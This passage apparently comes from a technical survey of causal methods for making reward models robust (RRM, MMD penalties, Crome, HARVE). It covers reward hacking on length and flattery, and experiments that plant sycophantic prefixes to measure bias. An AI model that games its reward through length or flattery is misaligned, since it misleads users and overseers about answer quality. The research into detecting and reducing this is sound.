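That arrow makes length a parent of the label, so the usual advice to keep the label's parents would mean keeping length. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a node for the true reward and treats the annotator's choice as a biased measurement of it. A footnote defines "true" as what the user believes to be true. A developer who removes length is deciding which of the annotators' reasons should count, and preference data can't determine that.

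### RRM: borrowing answers from other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, define an artefact as anything that depends on the two answers but not on the prompt. They show that if artefacts and quality always go together, training data can't reveal whether the artefact affects the preference. Their remedy is to add pairs that break the association, using answers written for other prompts:

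- An answer to this prompt beats an answer to a different one.
- Two answers to different prompts tie.

In the augmented data, a long, well-formatted answer loses or ties whenever it answers the wrong question. The longer answer won in about 60% of the original pairs, and augmentation made length much more balanced between winners and losers. The researchers dropped the added pairs that the ordinary reward model already judged well, and the training set still grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

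The base model was Gemma-2-9b-it, a language model with nine billion parameters. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on hard chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning.

The next table shows results for language models trained with each reward model. ODIN, an earlier method, learns a separate score for length and discards it. The win rates are against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval-2, and MT-Bench is a separate test.

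| Reward model | Win rate adjusted for length | Plain win rate | MT-Bench | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 7.27 | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 8.39 | 1,559 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 8.31 | 1,723 |

RRM gains 19 points on the adjusted win rate but only 2 on the plain one, so most of the improvement comes from answers getting shorter while winning about as often. ODIN gets most of the adjusted gain by dealing with length alone. Unlike ODIN, RRM can also reduce artefacts nobody has listed. In one test, the researchers put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the winning answers, and RRM then favoured answers with that phrase less than the ordinary reward model did.

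Liu and colleagues claim to prove that training on the added pairs removes the arrow from artefact to preference. But a reward model could score every off-topic answer at zero and rank on-topic answers by length. This rule fits all the added pairs and still rewards length. The added pairs make such a rule less likely, because it has to depend on topic as well as length, but they don't exclude it.

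### Penalizing a named artefact

Wang and colleagues use the MMD penalty that Veitch and colleagues derived from counterfactual invariance. They sort answers into bins by the artefact, for instance by length, and add to the preference loss

λ × Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′),

summed over all pairs of bins. The unconditional version compares all the answers in two bins. The conditional version compares winning answers with winning answers and losing ones with losing ones.

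To test for flattery, they put "Yes, you are right." in front of the winning answer in 80% of pairs and the losing answer in the rest. They then trained Llama-3 8B and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. This fell to 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

The conditional penalty's better result agrees with the rule from Kaur and colleagues, because the label determines the artefact here. But Wang and colleagues' own graph implies that the unconditional penalty should be used. The measure exaggerates the improvement, because a model that used the phrase in 97% of its answers, independently each time, would produce it 50 times in a row for only about 22% of prompts.

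The results on review sentiment are less consistent. The researchers filtered the data so that every positive review was associated with one topic, such as price. On Yelp reviews about price, the conditional penalty raised accuracy from 71% to 99% and cut the measured bias from 18.9 to 0.5. On IMDB film reviews, the unconditional penalty raised average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the topic from 74% to 88%. The conditional penalty reduced the bias there too, but it lowered that accuracy to 58%, not far above guessing, so a low bias score can mean that the model has stopped using the review.

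In a test of decisions about people of different ages, races and genders, the average discrimination score fell from 0.121 with the ordinary reward model to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional penalty. The choice of penalty matters in every experiment, and which penalty is better depends on the task.

### Naming the causes instead

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that names the qualities that make an answer good without naming the artefacts. A larger language model lists qualities such as factual accuracy, then rewrites answers to make one quality better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It also learns to score two answers as a tie when they are paired with an unrelated question.

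A nine-billion-parameter model that directly compares two answers got 81.2% on RewardBench with ordinary training, 82.5% with RRM and 87.8% with Crome. Most of Crome's gain over RRM was in safety (74.7% to 87.1%) and reasoning (87.3% to 94.4%). When the same base model scored each answer separately, Crome led RRM by only 2 points overall and did worse than RRM on hard chat questions. Crome also did better on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording or irrelevant addition that shouldn't change which answer is better.

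The graph may not be the source of these gains. The reward model also learns what a good answer looks like from the larger model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the test with a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, and Crome still beat RRM, by 85.2% to 82.5%. But Gemma-3-27B is still three times the size of the reward model. A fairer control would train a reward model on the same number of AI-written preference pairs made without a list of causes.

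Under the paper's theorem, the error depends only weakly on the number of artefacts, provided that changing a quality doesn't change any artefact. This assumption can fail because, as the paper notes, clearer answers are often longer. The ties are meant to correct for this, but the rule that counts length only for on-topic answers also fits them.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) adds a training signal that measures how well a model can predict the prompt from an answer. It reports a 3.6% gain in accuracy on RewardBench for a nine-billion-parameter model. *HARVE* (2026) instead edits a reward model after training. It uses pairs of good and "hacked" answers to find directions in the model's activations that are associated with hacking, then removes them from the layer that computes the score.

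| Method | What the developer must name | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|
| CFT | Nothing | The frozen and fine-tuned models have the stable factors in common |
| RRM | Nothing | Artefacts don't depend on the prompt |
| MMD penalty | The artefact, with its value for every answer | The chosen independence is the right one |
| Crome | The qualities of a good answer, which a language model can list | Rewriting one quality changes little else |
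| Causal Decomposition | Nothing | Answers that serve the prompt also help to predict it |
| HARVE | Kinds of hacking, with example pairs | A few internal directions capture them |

RRM doesn't require the developer to name artefacts in advance, but it can still miss some. It defines artefacts as features of an answer that don't depend on the prompt, which excludes flattery, because whether an answer flatters the user depends on what the user wrote. The MMD penalty can target flattery, but only if the developer thinks of it first.

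### Does scale remove the problem?

*Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis*, an Alignment Forum post from the time of GPT-3, argues that larger models and more data may not be enough. In its example, people wear shorts and buy ice cream on sunny days. People in shorts buy ice cream 90% of the time when it is sunny and 25% of the time when it isn't. If 80% of the days when people wear shorts are sunny, people in shorts buy ice cream 77% of the time overall. If only 20% of those days are sunny, they buy it 38% of the time.

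A model given the shorts but not the weather learns an average over the places in its training data. More data from the same mix only makes that average more precise. Even data from the new place doesn't help much if nothing in the input shows which examples came from there.

The second part of the argument is about acting on predictions. A model can predict ice cream sales well from shorts, but recommending shorts will fail to sell ice cream because the recommendation itself breaks the association. The post therefore predicts problems when developers train a model to predict text and then use it to make decisions.

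Commenters on the post gave several reasons to expect broad data to help. Text often states causes explicitly, so a model can learn that the moon causes tides without running an experiment. A model can also learn both the causal relationship and the spurious one, and use whichever fits the situation. One commenter added that spurious patterns compress the data less well than true causes, so larger models should eventually drop them. But a model may keep a spurious pattern that adds information, as colour does in the digits with corrupted labels.

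The post's arithmetic is right when the input contains no information about the weather. But a long document often reveals where it came from, and a model that infers the weather from the rest of the text doesn't have to rely on the average. Broad data help most with this kind of shift. The post replies that without domain labels or data from interventions, a model can't determine which hidden variable to infer. That claim is too strong for prediction alone, since many guesses about the hidden variable can give the same correct forecast, but the problem matters for a model that has to choose an action.

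Recent experiments on reward models suggest that the problem persists. *HARVE* tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs covering 13 kinds of hacking and found severe failures on some kinds. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) and *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) both cite earlier findings that combining several reward models reduces hacking without eliminating it. But these failures may come from the preference data, so they don't show that broader pretraining has failed.

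In Srivastava and colleagues' tests on one family of models, Crome's gain over ordinary training fell from 16.9 points with two billion parameters to 6.6 with nine billion for reward models that compare two answers directly. For reward models that score answers separately, the gain hardly changed, from 6.9 points to 6.3. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and frontier language models are far larger.

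### What a robust agent must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a result that bears on both sides of this dispute. The result concerns an agent that sees some facts about its surroundings and makes one decision, which doesn't change those surroundings. The agent's regret in a domain is how much worse it does than the best possible decision rule for that domain.

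Suppose the agent knows which intervention has occurred and has zero regret under every local intervention, such as setting a variable to a constant or shifting its value, and under every random mixture of these interventions. Then, for almost all such decision problems, its choices are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence its success. If its regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak arrows.

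An agent's choices can reveal a causal graph. For example, an agent must guess whether Y is 1 or 0 without seeing anything else. We set X to 1, and suppose Y would then be 1 with probability p. If we also force Y to 0 with probability q, Y is 1 with probability (1 − q)p, and a perfect agent switches its guess from 1 to 0 when this falls below one half. If it switches at q = 37.5%, p must be 80%. We then repeat the test with X set to 0. If the agent switches at about 17%, p is 60%, so X affects Y. If Y caused X instead, p would be the same in both tests.

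This standard of robustness differs from invariance. In the earlier toxin and symptom example, the invariant predictor ignores the symptom, so its regret is 0.5 when the symptom's response reverses. To avoid that regret, an agent has to know how the symptom works as well as what causes the disease.

The theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the same information as a graph, not that the agent stores one. It also requires the agent to be robust to a very large set of changes, and an agent that handles fewer of them may have learned much less. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar theorem for agents that pursue many different goals, but also shows that an agent optimal only for immediate results need not learn how its actions change the world.

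Most importantly, the theorem shows that robustness requires causal knowledge, but it doesn't show that any training method produces either one. Richens and Everitt say that training across many domains gives an agent a reason to learn a causal model, but the agent can't learn one that its data don't identify. For example, without further assumptions, no model of any size trained only on samples of X and Y from one domain can be guaranteed to handle every known change to them. Pretraining text contains much more than such samples, including reports of experiments and explanations of how things work, but the theorem doesn't establish whether that is enough.
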